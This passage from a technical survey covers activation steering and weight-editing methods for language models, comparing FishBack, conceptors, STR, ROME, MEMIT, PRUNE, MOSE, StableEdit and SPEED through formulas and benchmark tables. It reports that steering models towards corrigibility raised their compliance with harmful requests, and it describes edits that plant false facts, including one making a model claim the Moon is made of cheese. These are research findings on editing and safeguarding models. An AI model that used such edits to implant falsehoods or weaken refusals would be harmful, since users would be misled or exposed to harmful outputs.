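times the minimum. This is the square of the Kantorovich–Wielandt bound on an oblique eraser's gain. The example reaches it because q has equal components along the two axes.

The formula minimises the total change in the distribution, measured by KL divergence, which includes the wanted change. Wang and colleagues prove that it also minimises the unwanted change if every word pair has the same odds, so that "runs" is as likely relative to "run" as "walks" is relative to "walk". The constraint then fixes the wanted part of the KL divergence, so minimising the total also minimises the rest.

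### Why the inverse needs a ridge term

A singular G has no inverse, and if G is nearly singular, a tiny error in q can dominate the edit. Suppose G = diag(1, 10⁻⁸) and the true q is (1, 0), but the estimate is (1, 0.001). For ρ = 1, the formula gives an edit of about (0.01, 990), which has a length of 990 but changes the concept by only 1% of the intended amount. This happens because the formula relies on the second coordinate, which has no effect on the concept. Replacing G by G + αI with α = 0.001 gives about (1, 1), which has the intended effect and a length of 1.4.

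The right α depends on the scale of G. Multiplying every activation by 10, and adjusting the next layer to compensate, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but divides the eigenvalues of G by 100. A fixed α would then be 100 times larger relative to G. Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue, which also shrinks by a factor of 100. They prove that the edit then grows tenfold with the activations, as it should.

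The ridge term also biases the solution. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, it changes the component of G⁻¹q from qᵢ/λ to qᵢ/(λ + α). The difference is αqᵢ/(λ(λ + α)), which is largest relative to qᵢ when λ equals the smallest positive eigenvalue, m. If q has no component in the null space of G, the total bias is therefore at most

α‖q‖ / (m(m + α))

The exact solution G⁻¹q can be as long as ‖q‖/m, and the bound is α/(m + α) times that length. When the spectrum spans many orders of magnitude, m is usually far below the median, so this fraction is close to 1. The bound then allows the ridge to remove almost the whole component along the flattest direction.

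A second bound covers errors in G and q. Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of G + αI, and suppose that the errors in G and q have norms of at most η and ξ. As long as η is below s, the error in the regularised solution is at most

η‖q‖ / (s(s − η)) + ξ / (s − η)

With ‖q‖ = 1, s = 0.01 and errors of 0.001 in both G and q, the bound is about 11, compared with a maximum solution length of 100. If a larger α raises s to 0.1, the bound falls to 0.11 and the maximum length to 10. Increasing α therefore makes the solution less sensitive to errors in G and q but increases the bias.

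For the 8B models, Wang and colleagues have only an approximate G. They restrict the solution to its 50 strongest directions and keep the Jacobian fixed at its starting value. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results.

Even with the ridge penalty, the solution sometimes had such a small component along q that reaching the target required impractically long steps. The experiments therefore used a fixed angle between the edit and q, about 73 degrees for GPT-2 Small and 60 degrees for the 8B models. Only the direction of the edit's component perpendicular to q comes from the regularised solution, so the tested edits are not exactly the theoretical optimum.

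### Does the ill-conditioning do harm?

Let e be the difference between another edit and the best one δ, where both have the intended effect on the concept. Then qᵀe = 0. Since Gδ is parallel to q, eᵀGδ is also zero, and the extra KL is exactly

½eᵀGe = ½ Σ λᵢeᵢ²

in the quadratic approximation. So the directions in which inverting G puts the largest errors are also those in which an error of a given length costs least.

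A small eigenvalue makes the error in the edit larger but the output less sensitive to it, and these two effects cancel only partly. An error ε in q along a direction with eigenvalue λ becomes an error ε/λ in the edit, which adds about ½ε²/λ to the KL. With λ = 0.0001, the error in the edit is 10,000ε, but it changes the output as much as an error of 100ε would along a direction with λ = 1.

The cancellation is more complete if the error comes from β. In G = JᵀHJ, H measures how sensitive the next-token distribution is to the final activation. If J and H are invertible, multiplying the best edit, G⁻¹Jᵀβ, by J gives H⁻¹β, so the edit changes the final activation in the same way whichever layer it starts from. An error in β therefore also has the same effect at every layer, however ill-conditioned J is, but errors in J do not cancel in this way.

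These arguments rely on the quadratic approximation, which may not hold for an edit as long as 10,000ε. The guaranteed safe step length given earlier is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue, so it is tiny when G is ill-conditioned. Wang and colleagues tested whether longer steps fail in practice by building synthetic models in which they could compute the best edit exactly. They tested three sizes, with 300 cases each and ρ = 0.1.

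| Model size | Median step length ÷ guaranteed limit | Cosine with the exact best edit | KL of a step along q ÷ KL of FishBack's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1,183 | 0.997 | 2.39 |
| Small | 82 | 1.000 | 1.58 |
| Medium | 288 | 1.000 | 1.80 |

The guarantee is so conservative partly because it assumes the edit lies along the flattest direction, where the quadratic term is smallest. The advantage over a step along q tended to increase with κ (rank correlation 0.50 across all cases). The study shows that exceeding the limit need not spoil the direction, but not how far one can exceed it in a real transformer. In their language-model experiments, Wang and colleagues take up to 30 short steps and update the solution after each one.

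### Comparisons at matched concept change

Those experiments cover three verb forms: the third person ("runs"), the progressive ("running") and the past tense ("ran"). In each context, Wang and colleagues steered until the new form held 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability shared between the old and new forms. They then measured the off-target KL, which compares the distributions over all other tokens before and after steering. Matching the effect on the concept matters because a weak edit would otherwise look safer than a strong one.

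The table gives the median off-target KL of each alternative divided by that of FishBack. The results cover all four tested layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition (one prompt pair) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
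| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method, chosen separately for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack had the lower off-target KL in most cases, including 69% of cases against difference of means on GPT-2 Small. The existing methods are also at a disadvantage because each uses a fixed direction, whereas FishBack recomputes its direction for every context and at every step. The version that replaces G with the identity also follows the current gradient q, so comparing FishBack with that row gives the best estimate of what the metric itself contributes.

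These gains are far below the theoretical maximum. With a κ of 5×10⁷, the bound on the ratio exceeds ten million, but the median gain on GPT-2 Small was 1.30. The comparison is inexact because the bound concerns the total KL of the exact optimum, while the gain was measured on the off-target KL of the applied edit. A large κ allows a large saving only if q has suitable components along both sensitive and insensitive directions.

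At the deepest layers tested in the 8B models, about three-quarters of the way through, FishBack had no significant advantage over the identity version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better conditioning, since κ was 3 times lower in Llama and 40 times lower in Qwen than at the earliest layer tested. This explanation is weak for Llama, because κ barely changed between layer 16 (4.0×10³) and layer 24 (3.9×10³), while the number of significant comparisons with the alternatives fell from 10 of 18 to one.

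The direction of q is a better candidate. At the deepest layers, the gain tended to be larger when the output was more sensitive to the change q produced, with rank correlations of 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation at the deepest tested layer was −0.41, based on only 28 cases, and Wang and colleagues have no explanation for it.

Using the wrong metric can remove the benefit. A 2026 method by Park and colleagues applies H⁻¹β at the final layer. When Wang and colleagues used H at the earlier layers without accounting for J, the median off-target KL was 1.35–2.72 times FishBack's on GPT-2 Small and 1.41–3.56 times on Qwen. At three of the four layers tested on GPT-2 Small, this was worse than using no metric.

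The comparisons include only cases in which both methods reached the target. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, Activation Addition reached 13% of targets, so its ratio is based on a small minority of cases. On Qwen, FishBack reached 68–75% of targets, depending on the layer, while the identity version reached 23–36%.

Three verb endings are a narrow test of a general steering method, and a low off-target KL at the next token does not guarantee that a whole reply stays accurate or fluent. Wang and colleagues reply that testing more concepts could not change their proof, which holds for every q. But the proof relies on the quadratic approximation and the exact optimum, and it does not show how much the method will reduce off-target KL for sycophancy or refusal. FishBack also takes much more computation than adding a stored vector. On the 8B models, it initially needs roughly 280 partial forward passes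 for each context.

### Inverting the covariance instead

The covariance-corrected direction described earlier also involves an inverse, but of the covariance Σ of the activations. With a ridge term, it is

(Σ + αI)⁻¹μ

where μ is the difference between the class means. Σ records how the activations vary, whereas G records how the output responds to them. Reducing κ for Σ therefore does not necessarily reduce the effect on the output.

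In the running example, Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the true μ is (1, 0), and the estimate is (1, 0.01). The later layers have gains of 1 and 10. The second column of the table shows the unwanted output as a multiple of the wanted output. The third column covers the opposite case, where the true μ is (0, 0.1) and the estimate is (0.1, 0.1), so the error is in the high-variance coordinate.

| α | Error in the low-variance coordinate | Error in the high-variance coordinate |
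|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| α → ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row is the plain difference of means. Moving towards it fixes the first case but, in the second case, undoes the benefit of the correction.

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) steers a model's reasoning towards truthful answers using a regularised version of this direction, which replaces Σ with (1 − ζ)Σ + ζI. The identity term does not scale with the average variance, so the same ζ regularises more strongly in layers with small activations.

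Anyone who fits a ridge regression to class labels obtains the same direction. As *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (2026) explains in a study of detecting AI-generated images, the solution is

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are centred activations and y contains centred labels. Xᵀy is proportional to μ, and XᵀX is the number of examples n times the total covariance. The total covariance also includes the variation between the two classes, but that only adds a multiple of μμᵀ, which changes the length of the solution and not its direction. The ridge in the formula above is therefore α = λ/n, so a fixed λ regularises less as the dataset grows.

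A direction that separates two classes well is not necessarily a good one to steer along. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the plain difference of means steered better than classifier weights or principal components on most tasks. It notes that a vector derived from a classifier can be far from the ideal one when there are few samples.

Contrastive Covariance Steering, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, uses covariance information without inverting a matrix. For each concept, it subtracts the mean of all the concept means from the activations and averages their outer products to get a scatter matrix. It then subtracts a multiple of the other concepts' average scatter matrix from the target's scatter matrix, keeps the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues, and projects the target's mean displacement onto these eigenvectors. This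 removes directions in which the other concepts vary more than the target does.

A projection cannot enlarge an error in the mean, but the choice of eigenvectors can be unstable if the eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff are close. In the test described earlier, skewing the training data towards one topic lowered the score of uncorrected steering from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The projected version scored 0.543, and a version that removed the known topic direction scored 0.583.

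On AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards many concepts, the projected vectors scored 75–151% higher than difference of means across three models. Xenos and colleagues chose k and the subtraction weight separately for each concept. With one fixed setting, the method still beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better on AxBench, but not on the other three benchmarks. The method needs enough data for each concept, because the scatter matrices can be ill-conditioned when samples are scarce.

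### Soft projections and affine maps

Instead of adding a vector, some methods multiply the activation by a matrix. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, collect activations from prompts that show a behaviour and compute their average outer product R. The conceptor is

C = R(R + αI)⁻¹

and the edit replaces an activation h by a multiple of Ch. They write α as one over the square of a parameter called the aperture.

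C multiplies the component of h along each eigenvector of R by λ/(λ + α), the same factor as in ridge regularisation. This makes C a soft projection, whereas an ordinary projection either keeps or removes each component completely. The extra factor of R also protects C from the inverse's sensitivity to small eigenvalues. Since C = I − α(R + αI)⁻¹, an error E in R changes C by at most ‖E‖/α, however small the lowest eigenvalue is. Every factor is below 1, so C never lengthens an activation.

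Postmus and Abreu tested conceptors by steering GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to apply simple functions to words. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers and settings. Mean-centring subtracts a background average from the steering vector.

| Function | Addition | Addition with mean-centring | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitalisation | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
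| Country to capital city | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

The conceptor had two parameters to tune, compared with one for the vector, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more. The tasks are short, and Postmus and Abreu do not establish how the edit affects the model's other abilities.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested longer replies from two Gemma 2 models. They counted a configuration as degenerate if its replies were on average more than twice as long as normal, which usually meant that the model was repeating itself. By this measure, 58% of configurations were degenerate when they added a mean activation, 30% when they added a difference of means, 38% when they replaced the activation with a multiple of Ch, and 13% when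 they mixed Ch with the original activation. So a soft projection alone did not prevent degeneration, and keeping part of the original activation seems to have mattered more.

The projection may also have been less soft than the formula suggests. In the analysis of Gemma-2-2B with an aperture of 10, the factors λ/(λ + α) added up to about 196. The maximum was 200, one for each training sentence, so nearly every factor was close to 1. This conceptor was almost an ordinary projection onto the span of the 200 training activations, and it removed most of the other 2,104 dimensions.

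On 500 new prompts with Gemma-2-2B, the conceptor moved the sentiment score in the intended direction 68% of the time, compared with 56% for both kinds of addition. For political leaning and depression, the conceptor succeeded 53% and 54% of the time, and difference of means 50% on both. The comparison does not test the standard difference-of-means vector, because the one used here was the mean of positive and negative examples combined minus the mean of random sentences, and was meant to steer towards sentiment in general.

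A conceptor is the ridge regression that predicts activations from themselves. Ridge-fitted affine steering instead predicts the activations of one set of prompts from those of a matching set, such as French sentences from their English translations. The edit is

h → Wh + b, where W = S_yx(S_xx + λI)⁻¹

Here S_xx is the covariance of the source activations, S_yx is their cross-covariance with the target activations, and b makes the source mean map to the target mean. Unlike a fixed vector, W lets the edit depend on the activation.

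The ridge term shrinks W towards zero, so if λ is very large, every activation becomes the target mean and loses its information about the text. Fitting the change in the activation instead of the new activation avoids this problem, because the same penalty then shrinks the edit towards adding the difference of means.

An informal demonstration used the version that shrinks W towards zero to edit Gemma 3 1B so that it would output the claim that the Moon is made of cheese. With a small λ, the replies switched between rock and cheese. With λ above 1,500, the output was a fluent but invented explanation. This is consistent with heavy regularisation removing details that differ between examples, but a few replies cannot show how the edit affects other facts.

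### Training a replacement for the edited layer

All these methods leave the model's own computation unchanged. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the part that receives the edit, so that steering disturbs specified behaviours less. It replaces one layer's MLP with a transcoder, a network that converts its input into many features, most of them inactive, and computes the MLP's output from them. Steering then changes 256 of these features.

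They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector, using the sum of three losses:

1. With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour.
2. With steering on, its output distribution on harmful requests should stay close to the original model's.
3. With steering off, its output distribution on all the training data should stay close to the original model's.

They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector, and fit an ordinary steering vector to the features. Like FishBack's objective, the second loss penalises unwanted changes in the output distribution. However, STR changes a layer to suit the edit, whereas FishBack works with the existing layers and chooses an edit that suits them. STR does this only for the behaviours in its training data.

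The target behaviour was corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and modification. Yu and colleagues measured it as the probability that the model chose the corrigible answer, and safety as the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled. The 1,073 test requests came from three benchmarks they had not used in training. Each cell in the table gives corrigibility first and harmful compliance second, in per cent. The steering vector is a difference of means.

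| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1 / 11.4 | 80.3 / 45.9 | 78.5 / 10.9 | 79.5 / 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 / 17.2 | 83.2 / 25.8 | 79.3 / 16.3 | 82.2 / 14.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.2 / 10.9 | 81.5 / 32.8 | 78.2 / 11.1 | 84.1 / 12.3 |

The replacement removed most or all of the increase in harmful compliance. It also worked with a steering vector optimised only for corrigibility, lowering harmful compliance from 42.5% to 14.4% on Gemma-3-4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% on Gemma-3-12B. It helped less when the steering method already protected safety. With one such method, OPIUM, harmful compliance on Llama fell only from 17.4% to 16.5%, and the drop was not significant.

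Part of the gain in corrigibility comes from the replacement itself, which raises the score even without steering. Steering adds less to the replacement than to the original model: 1.0 point rather than 3.2 on Gemma-3-4B, 3.0 rather than 6.4 on Llama, and 5.9 rather than 8.3 on Gemma-3-12B. The replacement may therefore reduce side effects partly by making the model respond less to steering in general. Yu and colleagues used the same nominal steering strength throughout, so separating this effect from selective protection would require a comparison at equal gains in corrigibility.

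## Closed-form edits to weights and the growth of their condition numbers

STR trains a replacement for one layer, whereas many knowledge-editing methods use a formula to solve for a layer's new weights, usually to correct a fact the model has learned. If a layer multiplies its activation k by a weight matrix W, replacing W with W + Δ adds Δk to the layer's output and so to the residual stream. The edit therefore acts like a steering vector that depends on the activation. The formula for Δ contains a matrix inverse. When a model breaks down after many edits, some researchers blame the condition number of the edited matrix.

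### Solving for a new weight matrix

ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods from 2022 and 2023, edit the last matrix of an MLP. They treat it as a memory in which a key k, representing a subject such as the United States, retrieves a value v = Wk, which carries facts about that subject. Let the columns of K₀ be keys whose values should stay the same, K₁ the keys to edit, and V₁ their new values. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, describe the MEMIT approach as minimising

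β‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the importance of preserving old values. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(βK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix in the last bracket measures how strongly the keys use each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions that the preserved keys rarely use, which limits the damage to old facts. As with whitening, the inverse also magnifies errors most in these directions.

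Unified Concept Editing (UCE) applies the same idea to image generators. It edits the matrices that pass information from the text prompt to the picture. To erase Snoopy, for example, it makes the embedding of "Snoopy" produce the output that "dog" produced before. K₁ now contains the embeddings to erase and K₂ their replacements, so the new values are V₁ = WK₂. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, give the solution as

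Δ = αW(K₂ − K₁)K₁ᵀ(αK₁K₁ᵀ + βK₀K₀ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where α weights the erasure and λ is a ridge term that keeps the matrix invertible. This redirects a concept to another one, which is a different aim from linear guarding.

### One edit with a near-zero denominator

ROME edits one fact at a time and requires the new value exactly. Let S = K₀K₀ᵀ, and let r = v − Wk be the change needed in the value. The update that disturbs the preserved keys least is

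Δ = r(S⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀS⁻¹k)

This has the same form as the two-class LEACE formula. If S is positive definite, the denominator is positive, and the Kantorovich–Wielandt bound limits how much longer the update can be than the shortest one that makes the edit.

A single ROME edit can nevertheless make a model collapse. According to Xu and colleagues, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) identified ROME's use of two key vectors as a cause of failed edits, and Yang and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to differences between the keys' distributions. The algebra shows how such a mismatch can do so much damage. Let a be a second version of the key, for example one computed with different text before the subject. If a replaces k everywhere except in the last factor of the denominator, the update becomes

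Δ = r(S⁻¹a)ᵀ / (aᵀS⁻¹k)

The update still satisfies Δk = r, so the edit looks successful when tested on k. But the denominator no longer has to be positive and can be close to zero.

Suppose S is the identity, k = (1, 0), and one output should rise by 1. With a = k, the update is (1, 0). With a = (0.01, 1), the denominator is 0.01 and the update is (1, 100). Both updates raise the output for k by 1, but the second also raises the output for an unrelated key, (0, 1), by 100. The second update is also sensitive to small errors in a, since changing the first entry of a from 0.01 to 0.02 halves that side effect to 50.

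The ill-conditioned step in this example is the division by aᵀS⁻¹k. The condition number of S is 1, so adding a ridge term to S would not help. Using the same key throughout makes the denominator positive again.

### The condition-number account

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, proposed that the rising condition number of W explains why models lose general abilities over a long series of edits. Their theorem concerns a stored pair with Wk = v. After an edit changes W, it asks which new key k̃ would retrieve the old value v. If W is square and invertible, and ε is the norm of the update divided by the norm of W, their bound simplifies to

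‖k̃ − k‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ κε / (1 − κε)

provided that κε is below 1. The full theorem also covers rectangular matrices, and κ affects every term of that bound too.

However, the model does not look for a new key. It continues to use k, and the value it retrieves changes by Δk. Let W = diag(1, 0.001), so that κ = 1,000, and suppose an edit adds 0.0005 to the lower-left entry. The key that retrieves (1, 0) moves from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5), a change of 50%. But the old key now retrieves (1, 0.0005), a change of only 0.05%. The relative change in a retrieved value is at most

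ε‖W‖‖k‖ / ‖Wk‖

and the factor multiplying ε equals κ only if k lies along the direction where W has its smallest gain. The theorem therefore bounds a quantity that can be much larger than the disturbance in the model.

Ma and colleagues also measured the condition number κ of the edited matrix. They edited Llama 2 7B on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, using ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a separate network to produce the updates. With all three methods, κ rose rapidly as edits accumulated. The table gives the largest singular value of the sum of all updates so far.

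| Method | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 14.1 | 75.5 | 127.9 | 191.0 |
| MEMIT | 7.5 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 935 |
| ROME | 7.3 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 57.6 |

Updates that point the same way add up. Making the same edit N times would multiply the largest singular value by N, although the model would learn nothing after the first edit. Ma and colleagues regard the large singular values as a sign of this kind of overfitting. Their remedy, PRUNE, leaves the original W alone and compresses the accumulated update. It replaces every singular value s of the update that exceeds the largest singular value M of W with

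M + log(s/M)

where the base of the logarithm sets the strength of the compression. If M were 10 and the logarithm natural, the value of 935 in the table would become 14.5.

PRUNE helped considerably. One experiment used ROME to change Llama 2 7B's definitions of concepts, then tested how many edits the model recalled and how well it solved maths problems.

| Edits | Edits recalled, ROME | Edits recalled, with PRUNE | Maths score, ROME | Maths score, with PRUNE |
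|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 89.4% |
| 50 | 55.4% | 56.5% | 20.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 46.2% | 12.3% | 90.8% |
| 200 | 10.1% | 35.8% | 0% | 72.9% |

Compressing repeatedly during the series of edits works better than once at the end. After 500 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, repeated compression raised recall from 57% to 85%. PRUNE helped less with MEND, which degraded Llama 2 after about 10 edits without PRUNE and about 20 with it.

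### Condition number or size?

These results do not show that κ caused the damage. Ma and colleagues found that the largest singular value of the edited matrix kept rising while the smallest hardly changed. The condition number therefore rose almost in proportion to the largest singular value, which is itself a norm of the matrix. PRUNE lowers both κ and this norm, so its success could come from lowering either. Their plots also show that sharp rises in κ often accompanied sharp declines in scores on general tasks, but this correlation does not separate the effect of κ from that of the norm.

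In principle, the effects of κ and the size of the update are easy to separate, because κ is the ratio of W's largest singular value to its smallest. Scaling W leaves κ unchanged, and shrinking the smallest singular value raises κ without enlarging any output. The layer's own output therefore depends directly on the size of the update, not on κ. A useful experiment would compare updates of equal norm, some that raise the largest singular value and others that lower the smallest.

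Xu and colleagues instead hold both quantities fixed. Their method, MOSE, replaces W with RW, where R is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. R doesn't change the length of any vector, so every singular value of RW equals the corresponding one of W. To find R, they minimise the same objective as before, with RW in place of W + Δ. This reduces to making RA as close as possible to B, where

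A = [√β WK₀, WK₁] and B = [√β WK₀, V₁]

If BAᵀ has the singular value decomposition UDVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. The formula contains no inverse, but the problem can still be ill-posed, because R is not unique if BAᵀ is singular.

Each of two models received 4,000 successive edits from the CounterFact dataset. The table gives the percentage of edits the model recalled, the percentage it recalled when the question was rephrased, and the percentage of unrelated answers that did not change. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions orthogonal to the preserved keys.

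| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| PRUNE | 78.9 / 71.4 / 57.6 | 81.2 / 78.6 / 68.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.2 / 82.6 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 92.4 / 84.2 |
| MOSE | 98.9 / 98.6 / 89.7 | 99.8 / 99.0 / 91.0 |

MOSE also retained about 96% of the models' performance on general tasks. This is strong evidence that the method works, but it cannot show whether the constant norm or the constant κ was responsible.

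Keeping the norm and condition number κ constant is not enough to protect a model. For example, replacing W with −W preserves every singular value but reverses the sign of every output. To illustrate the theory, Xu and colleagues multiplied W by a series of random orthogonal matrices and confirmed that the norm and κ did not change, but such multiplications would also scramble the stored values. MOSE avoids this because its objective penalises changes to WK₀.

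Some of MOSE's advantage over the other methods may also come from which layers it edits. MOSE chooses a layer for each fact and also edits the two neighbouring layers. In an ablation on Llama 3 8B, editing one fixed layer gave the worst results, editing one chosen layer did better, and the full method did best.

### Normalising a long series of edits

*More Edits, More Stable* (May 2026) extends the series to hundreds of thousands of edits. Its method, StableEdit, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which indicates how the output should change. It whitens these gradients using a mean and covariance that it updates throughout the series. If H contains the layer's inputs for the current batch and V the desired output changes, computed from the whitened gradients, the update is

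Δ = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The whitening and the ridge regression each involve a matrix inversion. The paper tracks the condition number of the gradient covariance, which is different from the κ of W in PRUNE.

Because this covariance is worst conditioned early in the series, StableEdit begins with a warm-up of 2,000 extra edits, or 20,000 for the longest series, to make the first estimates more reliable. The table shows how removing each component of StableEdit affects its results on Mistral 7B after about 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to Wikidata.

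| Version | Edits recalled | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableEdit | 78.90% | 72.57% | 47.36% |
| Without warm-up | 76.96% | 71.13% | 46.84% |
| Without full whitening | 75.12% | 69.63% | 45.50% |
| Without normalisation | 39.13% | 38.18% | 41.61% |
| Unedited model | 39.14% | 38.21% | 41.62% |

Without normalisation, the scores are almost identical to the unedited model's, so the edits apparently had no effect, although the paper describes this result as a collapse. In related experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so whitening multiplies even the most variable direction by 100 to 1,000. Removing the whitening without raising the learning rate would make the updates tiny. This comparison therefore provides little evidence about conditioning, and the modest losses in the two rows above it are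 more informative.

After 500,000 edits, StableEdit recalled 72.4% of them on Llama 3 8B and 69.2% on Qwen2.5 7B. UltraEdit, an earlier method that rescales each coordinate separately, recalled 69.0% and 62.7%. On Qwen, the covariance's κ rose again at around 400,000 edits, and UltraEdit's performance then dropped sharply. StableEdit remained much more stable, so the rise in κ did not noticeably harm it, even though it inverts the full covariance and should therefore be the most exposed.

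*More Edits, More Stable* attributes stability to the size and overlap of the updates, without involving κ of the weight matrix. Measurements over 20,000 edits were consistent with this theory. With normalisation, the updates stayed bounded and successive ones were nearly perpendicular, while AlphaEdit's updates grew steadily. Overlap matters because 5,000 updates of equal size add up to a change about 71 times as large as one update if they are mutually perpendicular, but 5,000 times as large if they are identical. The theory would explain why some long series of edits do little harm, though it doesn't rule out a separate effect of κ.

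### Preserving other concepts in image generators

UCE's ridge term makes its matrix invertible but also introduces an error. Li and colleagues set out to prove that ‖ΔK₀‖², the change to the outputs of the preserved concepts, is always greater than a positive constant. Their lower bound is a product of several factors, including the square of the smallest singular value of W. A badly conditioned W can therefore make the bound very small, so the proof does not show that the change is large.

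The proof also needs the erased and preserved embeddings to overlap. Take one of each, both of length one, with cosine c, and set α = β = 1. UCE then changes the preserved concept's output by

λc / ((1 + λ)² − c²)

times the change intended for the erased concept. This is zero when c = 0, contrary to the general claim. For any c strictly between 0 and 1 it is positive, and it approaches zero as λ does.

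Li and colleagues' method, SPEED, makes the change to preserved concepts exactly zero. It finds the directions in which K₀K₀ᵀ has zero eigenvalues, where the preserved embeddings have no component. If P projects onto these directions, then PK₀ = 0, so an update of the form ΔP cannot affect any preserved concept. SPEED also penalises the size of the update, which has the same effect as a ridge term, but the resulting error affects only the erasure. The table applies both formulas to the two-concept example, with the same weight λ on SPEED's penalty and without SPEED's other components.

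| Cosine | λ | UCE: change to erased concept, % of intended | UCE: change to preserved concept, % of intended | Null-space update: change to erased concept, % of intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 87 | 7 | 86 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 64 | 31 | 49 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 91 | 8 | 91 |

When the concepts are nearly parallel, a smaller λ improves both methods in this example, but it also makes the update longer. At a cosine of 0.95, the update approaches 3.2 times the length of one that ignores the preserved concept as λ approaches zero. The longer update can disturb concepts that are not on the list.

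A long list of preserved concepts may leave no unused directions. The usual response is to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which breaks the guarantee just as truncation breaks linear guarding. SPEED instead shortens the list. It computes an update for the erasure alone, measures how much that update would change each preserved concept, and keeps the concepts with above-average changes. It then adds variations of these concepts, made by moving their embeddings along the directions in which W has the smallest gains. Finally, it requires the outputs for the start-of-text token and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, because every image depends on them.

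Li and colleagues erased up to 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a face classifier to check the images. Each cell gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the erased celebrities, followed by the percentage for 100 other celebrities. Both were about 90% before editing. The MACE method fine-tunes the model.

| Celebrities erased | UCE | MACE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|
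| 10 | 0.2 / 71.2 | 1.6 / 87.7 | 1.8 / 89.1 |
| 50 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 3.4 / 84.3 | 3.5 / 88.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 / 20.9 | 4.8 / 80.2 | 5.9 / 85.5 |

Erasing 100 celebrities took 5 seconds with SPEED, 2 seconds with UCE and 29 minutes with MACE. UCE erased the targets most completely but also erased most of the other celebrities. Li and colleagues attribute this damage to preservation errors that accumulate as more concepts are erased.

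The null-space constraint alone does not account for SPEED's results. After Van Gogh's style was erased, images in four other artists' styles changed by an average Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 50.4 with only the null-space constraint, 44.5 with UCE and 29.4 with the full method. FID is lower when two sets of images are more alike. UCE had an advantage in this comparison because it hardly erased the style. The score for how well images matched prompts naming Van Gogh fell only from 28.75 to 28.10 with UCE, but to 27.20 with the null-space constraint alone and 26.29 with SPEED. Filtering the list of preserved concepts produced the largest single improvement, lowering the FID from 48.2 to 38.0.

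## Reported side effects of steering and what causes them

Researchers have measured the side effects of steering far more often than they have tested what causes them. None of the experiments described below measured a condition number, so they provide only indirect evidence about ill-conditioning. The possible causes are a direction that the data determine poorly, a strong response from the later layers, a step that is too large, a concept that no single direction captures, and concepts that really are correlated.

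### Effects that reverse from one prompt to the next

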